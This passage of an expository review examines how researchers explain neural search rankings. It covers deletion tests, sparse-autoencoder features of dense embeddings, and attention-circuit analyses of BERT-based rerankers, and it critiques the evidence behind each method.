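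Deletion tests have produced sensible findings. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed words one at a time from documents scored by a BERT-based reranker. Each document's score depended on only a few words, often query words or words close to them in meaning. For another neural ranker, the important words seemed only loosely related to the query. *From What to How* (2025) studies a model that compares images with text by cosine similarity, and reports that gradient-based attribution methods consistently did better than simpler baselines in deletion tests.

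When deleting a word lowers a document's score, the drop is harder to interpret for dense retrievers than for BM25, because the deletion also changes the vectors of all the other words. Deletion also shortens the document, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers score short documents higher, so removing an irrelevant word might raise the score. Replacing the word with a placeholder avoids this, but the encoder may never have been trained on such text. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same number of words helps with both problems but doesn't remove them.

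Deletion tests may also favour explanations that credit only a few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that the tests disadvantage explanations that spread credit over many words, because a little noise can change the order in which the software deletes those words. The paper uses this to explain why its own method did worse on one version of the test, so some suspicion is fair. But the concern is relevant to dense retrieval if most scores depend on hundreds of word pairs.

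Different explanation methods don't reliably agree. Llordes and colleagues cite earlier work in which two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, gave widely varying explanations of neural rankings. Tests of faithfulness have a similar problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about language models, notes that each test relies on its own assumptions and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Opitz and colleagues say that no explanation method is guaranteed to be faithful, and suggest treating each one as a separate piece of evidence. For example, attributions and experiments with controlled sentences both suggest that similarity models pay too little attention to negation. In another experiment, most retrieval models performed at or below chance when ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A model did match "not good" with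 "bad" in the coffee example, but that single success doesn't outweigh these results.

A stricter test would use a ranking whose explanation is already known. Anand and colleagues include comparison with a transparent model among the ways to evaluate explanations, and BM25 is an obvious candidate. For the aspirin leaflet, a word-level method should attribute 7.23 points to "aspirin" and 2.30 to "dosage". The search for equivalent queries should return "aspirin dosage" itself, not another query that produces the same ten documents. Failure would be a good reason not to trust a method on dense retrievers, although success would not prove that it works on them.

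None of this shows whether explanations help people. Anand and colleagues complain that a surprising number of papers claim interpretability after showing users a few examples and asking whether the explanations seem good. They also describe a study comparing EXS, which uses LIME to explain a neural ranker, with ExDocS, which reorders search results using features that people can understand. Users rated the two about equally for completeness and transparency but found ExDocS more interpretable, although its rankings were worse. Because these ratings are opinions about explanations, Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction test would be more informative. If people with explanations predicted rankings no better than people without them, the explanations would have failed as a guide to the retriever, even if users found them clear.

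Fayyaz and colleagues took 60 searches in which a dense retriever had failed and used a method called DecompX to divide each score among pairs of query and document tokens. They used heatmaps of the results to identify possible biases, then tested for these with new pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The heatmaps didn't have to be faithful explanations of the scores, because the paired tests could have shown if one was misleading.

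## Breaking embeddings into named features

Rotating all the embeddings in a collection leaves every score unchanged, so single coordinates can't explain a ranking, though directions in the embedding space might. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to find thousands of meaningful directions at once, give each a short name, and explain a dense score by the names that a query and a document share.

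One obstacle is that an embedding seems to hold far more features than it has dimensions. A feature can be any recurring property of texts, such as a topic or a style of writing. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, explain this with the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can store many features in the same few dimensions because any one text has only a few of those features.

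Suppose embeddings have two numbers and there are three topics. Medicine points along (1, 0), law along (−0.5, 0.87) and sport along (−0.5, −0.87), so each coordinate reflects more than one topic. The embedding of a text about medicine and law is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). Its dot product is 0.5 with medicine, 0.5 with law and −1 with sport, so both topics in the text score higher than the absent one. But a text about all three topics would have the embedding (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them, so this way of identifying topics works only when few occur together.

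### The encoder, the sparsity rule and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a large number of embeddings, without changing the retriever. For an embedding $x$, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The encoder turns the embedding into one number per feature, called the feature's activation. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has a direction for every feature. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimizes the loss $L$, the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The loss measures only reconstruction error, so researchers have to check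 afterwards whether the features mean anything.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, did this for SimLM, a dense retriever whose embeddings have 768 numbers. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the embeddings of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. They applied the sparsity rule to a batch of texts at a time, so $k$ is the average number of features per text, and some passages get more than others.

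A language model then names the features. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to describe what they had in common in at most eight words. A passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, for example, activated features named "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and "Economic inflation definition and causes".

### Readable features lose more of the ranking

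Park and colleagues reran the search with every embedding replaced by its reconstruction to measure how much the ranking changed. They also tested whether each feature was coherent by giving GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it, and prompting it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right one time in ten.

| Average active features | Reconstruction error | MRR over the top ten | Odd-one-out accuracy |
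|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 0.829 |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 0.764 |
| Original embeddings | 0% | 0.411 | – |

Reconstruction error is given as a percentage of the error from always guessing the average embedding. With 32 active features, the reconstructions keep 80% of the original MRR, and with 128 they keep 90%. But the features become less coherent with each increase, and the explanation grows to about 128 names per text. An operator therefore has to choose between a shorter, clearer explanation and one that accounts for more of the ranking.

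With 32 features, SimLM's reconstructed embeddings also kept more of the original nDCG (83% to 84% on two sets of test queries) than those of two other retrievers (71% to 80%).

The features are much more coherent than the original coordinates, as expected from the rotation argument. When Park and colleagues ran the odd-one-out test on SimLM's 768 coordinates, accuracy was 0.46. This is still well above chance, so the coordinates aren't entirely meaningless in practice.

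Even a perfect set of features would not divide a score as neatly as BM25 does. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the score of two reconstructions, leaving out the decoder's constant term, is

$$\hat{q} \cdot \hat{d} = \sum_i \sum_j z^{(q)}_i\, z^{(d)}_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

A list of shared features covers only the terms where $i = j$. The other terms would vanish if all the directions were perpendicular, but 24,576 directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. In the example with three topics, a medical query and a legal document share no features, but their dot product is −0.5. If the query and document each have 32 active features, there are 1,024 terms, and at most 32 come from shared features.

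### Testing the names on people

Six graduate students in machine learning tried to use the names from the 32-feature version. In one task, they saw the features of a passage and picked the correct passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. The other task was similar to the prediction test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. The students saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and predicted which passage SimLM ranked higher. They were right 90.3% to 93.8% of the time, depending on the kind of pair.

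Park and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people predict the model more accurately, but they report no control group that made predictions without them. The students could read both passages, so they may often have predicted correctly just by judging which one suited the query better. The most convincing result is the 92.1% accuracy on pairs in which SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and left out a relevant one, since judging by relevance alone would tend to give the wrong answer.

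Even in those pairs, something other than the names may have helped the students. They also saw the activations, with the features that each passage shared with the query highlighted. For a query about the weather in Jamaica, the query's strongest feature had an activation of 9.29 in one passage and 3.65 in the other, so a student could have compared the numbers without reading any names. A fair test would need one group that saw only the passages and another that saw the numbers with the names removed.

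Park and colleagues also multiplied each of the students' activations by the feature's inverse document frequency, which BM25 uses to give common words less weight. SimLM does not make this correction. In the passage about the 1960s, a feature called "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had a raw activation of 4.94, far above the others shown, but the correction reduced it to zero because nearly every passage activates it. This makes the list easier to read. But a common feature can still affect SimLM's ranking if some passages activate it more strongly than others, and the corrected list would hide that.

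Explanations of single failures need the same caution. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left a correct passage about viruses out of the top 1,000. Park and colleagues attribute this to a feature about the immune system that the query shared with the wrong passage, and add that the correct passage's feature for viruses that need host cells was not active in the query. This is plausible, but the listed features don't settle why the correct passage ranked so low. It also shared a feature about living things with the query, and it activated the shared feature for pathogens more strongly than the wrong passage did (3.66 compared with 2.84).

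### A search index made of features

The features can also replace the embeddings in the search itself. Park and colleagues built an inverted index that lists the passages in which each feature is active. They scored passages with a formula modelled on BM25, using activations in place of word counts and giving rare features more weight. The method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.368 over the top ten results, compared with 0.183 for BM25, 0.340 for a version of SPLADE (a learned sparse retriever that weights vocabulary words), and 0.411 for SimLM. The index takes up 1.27 gigabytes, while SimLM's takes up 26.

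Much of the advantage over BM25 comes from queries and passages that use different words for the same thing. For 988 of the 6,980 test queries, BM25 did not rank the marked passage in its top 1,000. On these queries, the feature index reached an MRR of 0.143 and SimLM reached 0.185. In one case, the query used "womb" and the passage used "uterus", but both had features for the anatomy of the uterus and for stages of pregnancy.

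In this index, the sum over shared features is the actual score, so a person could check it line by line, as with BM25. The activations that go into the sum can't be checked this way because a neural network produces them. The settings are also harder to interpret than BM25's. Tuning set $b$ to 3.0, although 0 means no length correction and 1 means full correction. Because the index ranks passages differently from SimLM, its scores don't explain SimLM's results.

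Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, object that the index loses too much accuracy and that Park and colleagues tested it only on the collection used to train the autoencoder. They instead train an autoencoder on general web text and apply it to each token's vector before pooling. They keep 16 of 32,768 features per token, sum each feature's activations over the whole text and rank the results with BM25. For both single-vector retrievers they tried, this matched or beat the retriever's own cosine scores, and it did much better on LIMIT, the artificial benchmark on which single-vector models fail.

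If BM25 can rank better with a model's features than the model's own score does, the features must contain information that the score uses badly or not at all. That information can improve search, but it makes the retriever's ranking harder to explain, because finding a feature inside the retriever is not enough to show that the ranking depends on it.

### Training for retrieval, and steering

An autoencoder can reconstruct each embedding fairly well and still put passages in the wrong order, because small errors matter when scores are close. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, added a second loss for this. For each query, it turns the scores of 16 relevant passages into shares that add up to one, $P$ for the original embeddings and $\hat{P}$ for the reconstructions, and penalises the difference between them:

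$$L_{\text{KLD}} = \sum_{q}\sum_{d} P(q,d)\,\ln\frac{P(q,d)}{\hat{P}(q,d)}$$

If three passages have original shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, reconstructed shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.09. Swapping the top two passages' shares, so that the reconstruction is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, gives a loss of 0.63.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on BGE, another dense retriever, with 128 active features. The reconstructed embeddings had an MRR of 0.346 on MS MARCO, 96% of the original 0.361. Searching with the features alone gave 0.331, compared with 0.276 without the second loss. On other collections, the reconstructions kept 92% of the original performance and the features alone kept 81%. For medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) also combines a reconstruction loss with one based on relevant query-document pairs.

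Kang and colleagues argue that this accuracy makes the interpretation genuine. The accuracy does show that the features keep most of the information the ranking needs, but not that the names describe that information correctly, since the search would work just as well with the names shuffled.

A more direct test is steering, in which the researcher raises or lowers a feature in the query and searches again. As O'Neill and colleagues note, raising a feature by an amount $\delta$ and decoding is the same as adding $\delta w$ to the embedding, where $w$ is the feature's direction. The dot product with a document $d$ then changes by $\delta\,(w \cdot d)$, so documents that point along $w$ move up the ranking.

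For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", Kang and colleagues strengthened a feature named for employment and wages, and the number of top-five passages on that topic rose from two to three. When they instead strengthened a feature named for learning and growth, the number of passages on that topic rose from three to five. With a different retriever, strengthening a feature about energy and healing in a query about rehabilitation left the count at zero. They say the relationship between features and results is still correlational and that adjusting features may not have the desired effect. In another experiment they raised MRR to 1.0, but they did so by strengthening the query's main feature in documents they already knew to be relevant.

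O'Neill and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with astronomy and computer science abstracts. They switched off one feature of a query and strengthened an unrelated one. A language model then compared the old and new results and picked the changed features from five names. At the same similarity to the original query, editing features worked about 20% better than having a language model rewrite the query. The result supports the names as well as the directions, although the researchers used only features whose names had done very well in an earlier test.

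The same tools can show the effect of changing a query. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares a query's active features before and after adding text to it, layer by layer through the retriever.

### Features from rewritten documents

Features of ordinary embeddings can be too general to explain a match. *Xetrieval* gives the example of a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage about surplus value. An ordinary autoencoder found two shared features, one for explanations of economic theory and one for "Detailed explanations of concepts".

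*Xetrieval* supplements the document's embedding with three others to get more specific features. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a description of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. The retriever embeds these texts, and three small networks learn to predict their embeddings from the document's own. The networks can then predict the three embeddings for a new document without the language model. The explanation lists every feature that is active in both the query and at least one of the document's four embeddings. For the Marx passage, it included "Capitalist employment and wage labor" and "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

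The surplus value feature was active only in the predicted embeddings, which the retriever never uses. The first version of *Xetrieval*, from May 2026, called these embeddings "reasoning-enhanced". For the retriever e5-large, adding them to the scoring raised average nDCG over seven benchmarks by 2.7 percentage points. It is therefore unclear whether features found this way explain the original score or an improved one.

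*Xetrieval* answers with an experiment on the original document embedding $d$. Let $\Pi_S$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the directions of the selected features, and $b$ the decoder's constant term. The experiment either erases that part of the embedding or keeps only that part:

$$d_{\text{erase}} = d - \Pi_S(d - b), \qquad d_{\text{keep}} = b + \Pi_S(d - b)$$

A query (0.6, 0.8) and a document (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. Suppose they share one feature, whose direction is (0.5, 0.87), and $b$ is zero. Erasing that direction from the document lowers the cosine to 0.12. Keeping only that direction instead raises it to 0.99.

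On all seven benchmarks, erasing the selected features lowered the original similarity score, and keeping only those features raised it. These effects were larger than with features from an ordinary autoencoder. Features that were active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect. The selected features therefore affect the original score, even when the method found them through the predicted embeddings.

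Part of this result is almost automatic. Features that are active in the query tend to point towards it, and removing any such direction from a document lowers the document's cosine similarity with the query. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is more informative. The revised version of *Xetrieval* erases equal numbers of features for both methods, which matters because erasing more directions removes more of the embedding. But to match the numbers, it uses only the strongest of *Xetrieval*'s shared features and all of the ordinary autoencoder's. A stricter control would erase unnamed directions that were just as close to the query. The experiment also edits whole sets of features at once, so it can't confirm that the surplus value feature in particular raised the Marx passage's score.

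The first version of *Xetrieval* acknowledges that the method covers only the final embedding and not the network that produces it, and that sparse autoencoders have limited fidelity and detail. It recommends using the explanations for analysis rather than as definitive justifications in high-stakes settings.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Each embedding is the sum of its reconstruction and a leftover part, so $q = \hat{q} + e_q$ and $d = \hat{d} + e_d$. The original score is then

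$$q \cdot d = \hat{q} \cdot \hat{d} + \hat{q} \cdot e_d + e_q \cdot \hat{d} + e_q \cdot e_d$$

The features describe only the first of these four terms. In Park and colleagues' results with 32 features, dropping the leftover barely lowered recall at 1,000, from 0.986 to 0.964, but it cut MRR by a fifth. The leftover therefore seems to be more than noise and to help determine which of many plausible passages ranks first. Leaving it unexplained is a serious gap for RAG, where a system may pass only five passages to the generator.

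The information missing from the features probably includes names and numbers. The BM25 index of the same passages has 2.66 million distinct terms, while the feature index uses fewer than 19,000 features, far too few for every surname or product code to have its own. Morris and colleagues could often recover names from embeddings, so the embeddings may well contain this information. If a dense retriever ranks a note first because it contains "Hendricks", the features might show only that the note is medical and about a patient.

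A retriever's preference for short documents could also go unnoticed. It might be in the part of the embedding that the features don't capture, or it might be spread over many features whose names refer only to topics. A language model that labels a feature "Pregnancy milestones" after reading 30 passages about pregnancy would probably not mention that most of them are short.

The operator can at least measure how much the reconstruction changes a particular result's rank by scoring it again with the reconstructed embeddings. If a passage falls from second place to fortieth, the named features don't explain why it was second. If it stays second, the features might explain its rank, but the reconstruction could also have produced the same rank for different reasons.

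### How reliable the names are

Some machine-written names are poor. In Kang and colleagues' work, a passage about divorce lawyers' fees activated a feature named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The feature may respond to both senses of the word "court", or the name may combine two unrelated patterns. For the query "best wr in nfl history", one of the top features was named "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron". These words have nothing to do with football and seem to come from the naming procedure.

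Park and colleagues' examples have the same problem among the weaker features. One passage in their study listed searches about curing sunburn on the forehead, typhoid and other complaints. Its strongest feature was about foreheads, but others were about llamas, bearded dragons and the town of Reston (perhaps because the passage mentions Restylane, a cosmetic filler). A student could identify the passage from the forehead feature alone, so the 94.3% success rate doesn't show that most of the names were right.

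One reason may be that the language model sees only the texts that activate a feature most, while explanations also use the feature when it is weakly active. The odd-one-out test has the same weakness because it also uses the strongest examples. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this by having one language model name each feature and another use the name to predict whether the feature would be active in randomly chosen abstracts. The median correlation between the predictions and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the autoencoder, but only 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science.

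The set of features also depends on how the autoencoder was built. O'Neill and colleagues found that larger autoencoders often split a broad feature into several narrower ones, so a larger one can give a more specific explanation of the same retriever. Park and colleagues expect their features to be incomplete and to depend on the training data.

The two versions of *Xetrieval* give quite different explanations of e5-large's score for the same pair, the question about Marx and the passage on surplus value. The first version listed four shared features, which were about economic theory, philosophical debates, explanations of complex ideas and government policies. The revised version lists wage labour, surplus value and income distribution. Repeating the training and comparing the results would show which features are stable. O'Neill and colleagues found that some features recur in autoencoders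 of different sizes, with nearly the same direction and a very similar name. An explanation built from those features would deserve more trust.

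## What happens inside rerankers and encoders

A sparse autoencoder can identify the features in a finished embedding, but it doesn't show how the network produced them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that process by working out which parts of the network carry out each step of the computation. In search, much of this work concerns cross-encoders, which are rerankers that process the query and the document together.

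### From a pair of texts to one score

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cross-encoder design. The input is one sequence consisting of an opening marker, the query, a separator, the document and another separator. Each layer updates every token's vector using the others, as in a dense retriever's encoder. Because the query and document are in the same sequence, the vector at "aspirin" in the query can depend on the document. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the opening marker's vector into the relevance score.

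Attention heads move information between tokens, and every layer has several of them. For each token $j$, a head gives every token $i$ in the input a weight:

$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{jk}}}, \qquad s_{ji} = \frac{(W_Q\,x_j)\cdot(W_K\,x_i)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $x_j$ and $x_i$ are the tokens' current vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the network learned in training, and $m$ is the number of dimensions the head works in. The weights for each token $j$ add up to one. The head uses them to average information from all the tokens, and the layer adds the result to the vector of token $j$. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

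Suppose an attention head gives "aspirin" in the query raw scores of 2 for "acetylsalicylic", 0 for "acid" and 0 for "dose" in the pharmacist's note. If we ignore the rest of the input, the attention weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of what this head adds to "aspirin" comes from "acetylsalicylic". Anyone with the model can read these weights. They show where information moves, but not whether the relevance score depends on it.

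### Ablation and patching

Researchers find out what the score depends on by changing something inside the network and running it again. A toy reranker with three heads shows the main methods. Head A outputs 1 if the document contains "aspirin" and 0 if it doesn't. Of the two later heads, B triples this number and C copies it. The score is 1 plus the outputs of B and C, so a document without "aspirin" scores 1, and the same document with "aspirin" added scores 5.

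Ablation disables a part, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many texts. If the researcher sets A's output to zero while the reranker processes the document with "aspirin", the score falls from 5 to 1.

Activation patching copies the output of one part of a model from one run into another. The researcher saves A's output for the document with "aspirin", then runs the model on the document without the word and inserts the saved value. The score rises from 1 to 5, so A carries the whole difference in score between the two documents.

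Path patching tests one connection at a time. The researcher passes the saved value to B only, while C receives the value it would normally receive. The score rises to 4, so A contributes three of the four points through B. In a real network, the researcher starts at the score, finds the heads that feed into it directly, then the heads that feed into those, and continues back to the input.

### A matching circuit in MiniLM

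Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, used path patching on a version of MiniLM, a 12-layer reranker trained on MS MARCO. They used the retrieval axioms to make pairs of documents that differ in one respect. In one example, the original document says that Quebec is a small city in Canada. One altered version adds another "Quebec" at the end, and another adds "Toronto", a related word. They then copied outputs from the model's run on an altered document into its run on the original to trace the path from an extra match to the score.

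Researchers found three groups of attention heads. Their example pairs the query "Where is Wellesley" with a document that describes Wellesley as a college in Massachusetts.

In the first nine layers, 13 matching heads connect the query with the document. For the query word "Wellesley", these heads assign a large weight to "Wellesley" in the document and a smaller one to "college". In these heads, the attention between two words had an average correlation of 0.50 with their similarity, compared with 0.13 in other heads. Adding up a query word's attention over the document gives a soft word count, in which a related word counts as a partial match.

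Two heads in the ninth and tenth layers then spread information from the rarer query words to the others, so "where" and "is" pick up some of the match for "Wellesley". BM25 never mixes query words like this. Four heads in the eleventh layer then carry the information from the query words to the opening marker. One takes information mainly from the rarest query words, another from the most common, and the other two from those in between.

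The reranker is not given the number of documents that contain each word, so it must have learned from training which words are rare. Lu and colleagues looked for this information in the embedding matrix, a table of starting vectors with a row for each of about 30,500 tokens. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the table into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the table each one accounts for. The strongest direction gives every token a single number, and these numbers had a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency in MS MARCO. Rare words tend to have low numbers and common words high ones, although rarity accounts for only about half of the variation.

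To test whether the reranker uses this number, they edited it. For the query "computer science department number", one document was "computer computer computer" and another was "science science science". Making "computer" look rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's, and making it look more common had the opposite effect. The trend reversed slightly over parts of the range. The edit also changed how much attention one of the four final heads gave to "computer", which fits the proposed circuit.

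An operator can use the same edit to reduce the influence of a chosen word without retraining the model. Lu and colleagues collected 17,537 cases in which adding an offensive word to a document had clearly raised its score. When they made the word look much more common to the reranker, the altered document ranked below its clean version in about 80% of cases, and in one setting the reranker's nDCG fell by only 1.4%.

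The evidence that the matching heads also imitate BM25's other two corrections is weaker. When Lu and colleagues replaced "it" with "Quebec" in one sentence after another, attention to the word rose sharply at its first occurrence and only a little after that. This looks like the effect of BM25's setting $k_1$. But attention weights have to add up to one, which produces a similar curve by itself. If each occurrence of a word has weight $w$ before this normalisation and the rest of the input has weight $R$ in total, the share that goes to $f$ occurrences is

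$$\frac{f w}{f w + R} = \frac{f}{f + R/w}$$

BM25's curve for a document of average length has the same shape, with $k_1$ in place of $R/w$. If $R/w$ is 2, the shares for one, two and three occurrences are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60. Real heads are more complicated because repeating a word also changes the vectors around it. Still, a head that matches words could show diminishing returns without having learned them as a rule about relevance.

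By the same formula, extra irrelevant text should increase $R$ and reduce the attention that a matching word receives. The main text of *Pathway to Relevance* reports such a decrease, but its appendix reports that attention to both matching and non-matching words rose as documents got longer, even though the reranker's score fell. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), reports only the rise. If attention does rise with length, the matching heads don't apply the length correction themselves, and some later part of the network must lower the score for longer documents.

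Lu and colleagues also ablated all 13 matching heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The average score fell from 5.15 to −4.39 for documents with an added query word, and from −2.00 to −4.61 for those with an added related word. The heads clearly matter, but the paper reports no figures for ablating 13 other heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from losing the matches and how much from disabling a large part of the network.

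### How much of the score the circuit explains

To check the whole account, Lu and colleagues tried to predict the reranker's scores from the circuit alone. For each query token, they took its rarity number, its soft counts from the 13 heads, and the products of the two. They fitted a linear regression, which predicts the score as a weighted sum of these values. On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the predictions correlated with the reranker's real scores at 0.82, compared with 0.42 for tuned BM25.

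A larger test pooled about 278,000 examples from 12 datasets and used a separate regression for each query length from one to 22 tokens. The median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25 and almost zero for regressions on random numbers. The circuit therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and BM25 for about 21%.

Lu and colleagues fitted new regressions to the new data, so the result suggests that the same ingredients are useful on other collections, but it doesn't show that one fixed formula works everywhere. Each correlation also covers many queries, whereas a search engine orders documents for one query at a time. On a measure that compares the order of the results, the median correlation between the circuit and the reranker was 0.76 and the mean was 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the two orders must have been quite different for some queries.

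The nDCG results are harder to interpret:

| Ranking method | Median nDCG | Mean nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM reranker | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| Linear model of the circuit | 0.431 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| Regression on random numbers | 0.356 | 0.350 |

Lu and colleagues point out that the linear model reaches about 88% of the reranker's nDCG. But each query had only ten candidates, all of them BM25's top results, so even a poor order scores fairly well. The random regression reaches 69%, and the linear model closes only about 63% of the gap between that score and the reranker's.

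BM25 also matched the reranker on the median and did slightly better on the mean, so the reranker did not improve on BM25's order in this test. It had little opportunity to, because a document that shares no words with the query, such as the pharmacist's note, would never have been a candidate. Describing the reranker as a kind of BM25 could look fairly complete on these lists and still miss what makes the reranker useful elsewhere.

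Lu and colleagues say that their account leaves out the feed-forward networks, perhaps some other attention heads, and world knowledge the model learned before it was trained for search. They also acknowledge that other formulas use similar components. TF-IDF, for example, combines word counts with rarity. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that MiniLM weights soft matches by rarity than to the claim that it resembles BM25 specifically.

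### Three rerankers with similar results

Vast and colleagues compared MiniLM, the reranker that Lu and colleagues studied, with two others, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. MonoBERT-large has about ten times as many parameters as MiniLM and twice as many layers, but all three rank about equally well. On web queries from 2019 with relevance judgments by trained assessors, MiniLM had an nDCG of 0.74, MonoBERT-base 0.73 and MonoBERT-large 0.71. On questions about COVID-19, which are unlike the training data, the figures were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.70.

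In all three models, the query and document exchange information in the early and middle layers. This information then collects in the query tokens and reaches the opening marker only in the last few layers. Vast and colleagues found this sequence with several methods, including blocking attention between chosen parts of the input. When they blocked all attention within and between the query and the document, the rankings of web search results became no better than random.

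They also compared the attention each head gives to relevant documents with the attention it gives to randomly chosen ones, and the results support Lu and colleagues on the matching heads. Two heads stood out in MiniLM, and the earlier version of Lu and colleagues' paper had listed both among the three most important matching heads. The agreement between two quite different methods is good evidence that these heads detect matches.

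The three models build the final score differently. MiniLM moves relevance information into the opening marker within about one to three layers, mostly from the query tokens. MonoBERT-large does this over more layers, also takes information directly from the document, and keeps processing the information once it is in the marker. MonoBERT-base behaves partly like each of the others. The matching heads in MonoBERT-large are mostly in the middle and later layers, while those in MiniLM are spread across almost all layers.

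MonoBERT-large's two strongest matching heads no longer stood out when the irrelevant documents came from BM25 and so shared many words with the query. The most important parts of the two MonoBERT models also varied more across datasets than MiniLM's did. A circuit found in one reranker may therefore not exist in another with the same nDCG, and a circuit found on web queries may not explain the same model's results on medical questions.

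Vast and colleagues' most surprising result is that MiniLM kept around 80% of its ranking performance when they stopped the opening marker from receiving anything from other tokens in any layer. The marker starts with the same vector for every document, so information about the document must still have been reaching it, as Vast and colleagues acknowledge. This probably happened because they set the blocked attention weights to zero without rescaling the marker's weight on itself, which therefore still depended on the document. For example, that weight is 0.3 if the other tokens would have received 70% of the attention, and 0.9 if they would have received 10%.

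Vast and colleagues then took a query and an unrelated document, blocked all other attention, and raised the marker's attention weight on itself from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92). The relationship was uneven in MonoBERT-base (0.73) and almost absent in MonoBERT-large (0.14). Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM may treat a document as relevant unless it detects signs of irrelevance. This hypothesis comes from an artificial test on a single pair of texts, though the earlier ablations are consistent with it.

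It doesn't necessarily contradict the account by Lu and colleagues. If "aspirin" is worth 4.60 points and "dosage" 2.30, a formula can start at 0 and add points for each word the document contains, or start at 6.90 and subtract points for each word it lacks. A document gets the same score either way. In a neural network, though, the two methods could give different scores to a strange document, such as a page of garbled text, in which the network detects neither a match nor a sign of irrelevance. Subtracting could leave that page with a high score, which would mislead someone who assumes that a high score always reflects a match.

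### Word repetition in a dense retriever

Similar methods work on dense retrievers. In 2024, Catherine Chen, Jack Merullo and Carsten Eickhoff used activation patching on TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads each, and reported that four heads carry information about how often a word occurs. In 2025, van Marken and Petcu repeated the work with some corrections to the code and found three such heads (*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*).

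They added a query word to the end of a document and, to keep the lengths equal, the filler word "a" to the end of a comparison copy. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with the query word into the run with the filler. In two of the three heads, one in the first layer and one in the second, the added word gives most of its attention to other occurrences of the same word. The third head, in the third layer, shifts attention towards the opening marker. Information about the added word collects in the marker over the last two layers, and TAS-B uses the marker's final vector to compute the score.

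TAS-B embeds a document before any query arrives, so these attention heads have no access to the user's search terms. They seem to detect repetition of any word. This could explain how word frequency is encoded in a dense embedding, but its effect on a particular search still depends on how the document's embedding compares with the query's.

The position of the added word made a large difference. When van Marken and Petcu put it at the beginning of the document, the same three heads had a negative effect, and the added word's vector alone accounted for most of the change in score. They conclude that TAS-B gives more importance to a word's first occurrence, which differs from the original study's result. BM25 ignores position, so a user who knew only that TAS-B contains a word counter would not expect position to matter.

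Both studies used the 100 queries for which an added word changed the scores most. The heads mattered for documents that already ranked in the top tenth of the results but had little effect on those in the bottom tenth. The experiments therefore found the mechanism in the cases where it is strongest and don't measure how much it contributes to an ordinary search. Van Marken and Petcu also tested adding a word repeatedly and report that each addition raises TAS-B's score by less, as the axiom requires. After ten additions, each further one raised the score by less than 0.5%.

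### Circuit tests can prefer the wrong circuit

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by keeping its parts, replacing the signals from the rest of the network, and checking how closely the output matches the full model's. They call this match the circuit's faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than for explanations in general. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this test can mislead. Replacing the signals changes the inputs to the remaining parts, so a circuit can score well because it happens to produce the right output from unusual inputs, rather than because the intact model works that way.

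Researchers compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, found by four automatic search methods, on four language-model tasks, such as completing a year so that it is later than another. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the standard test gave a better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts.

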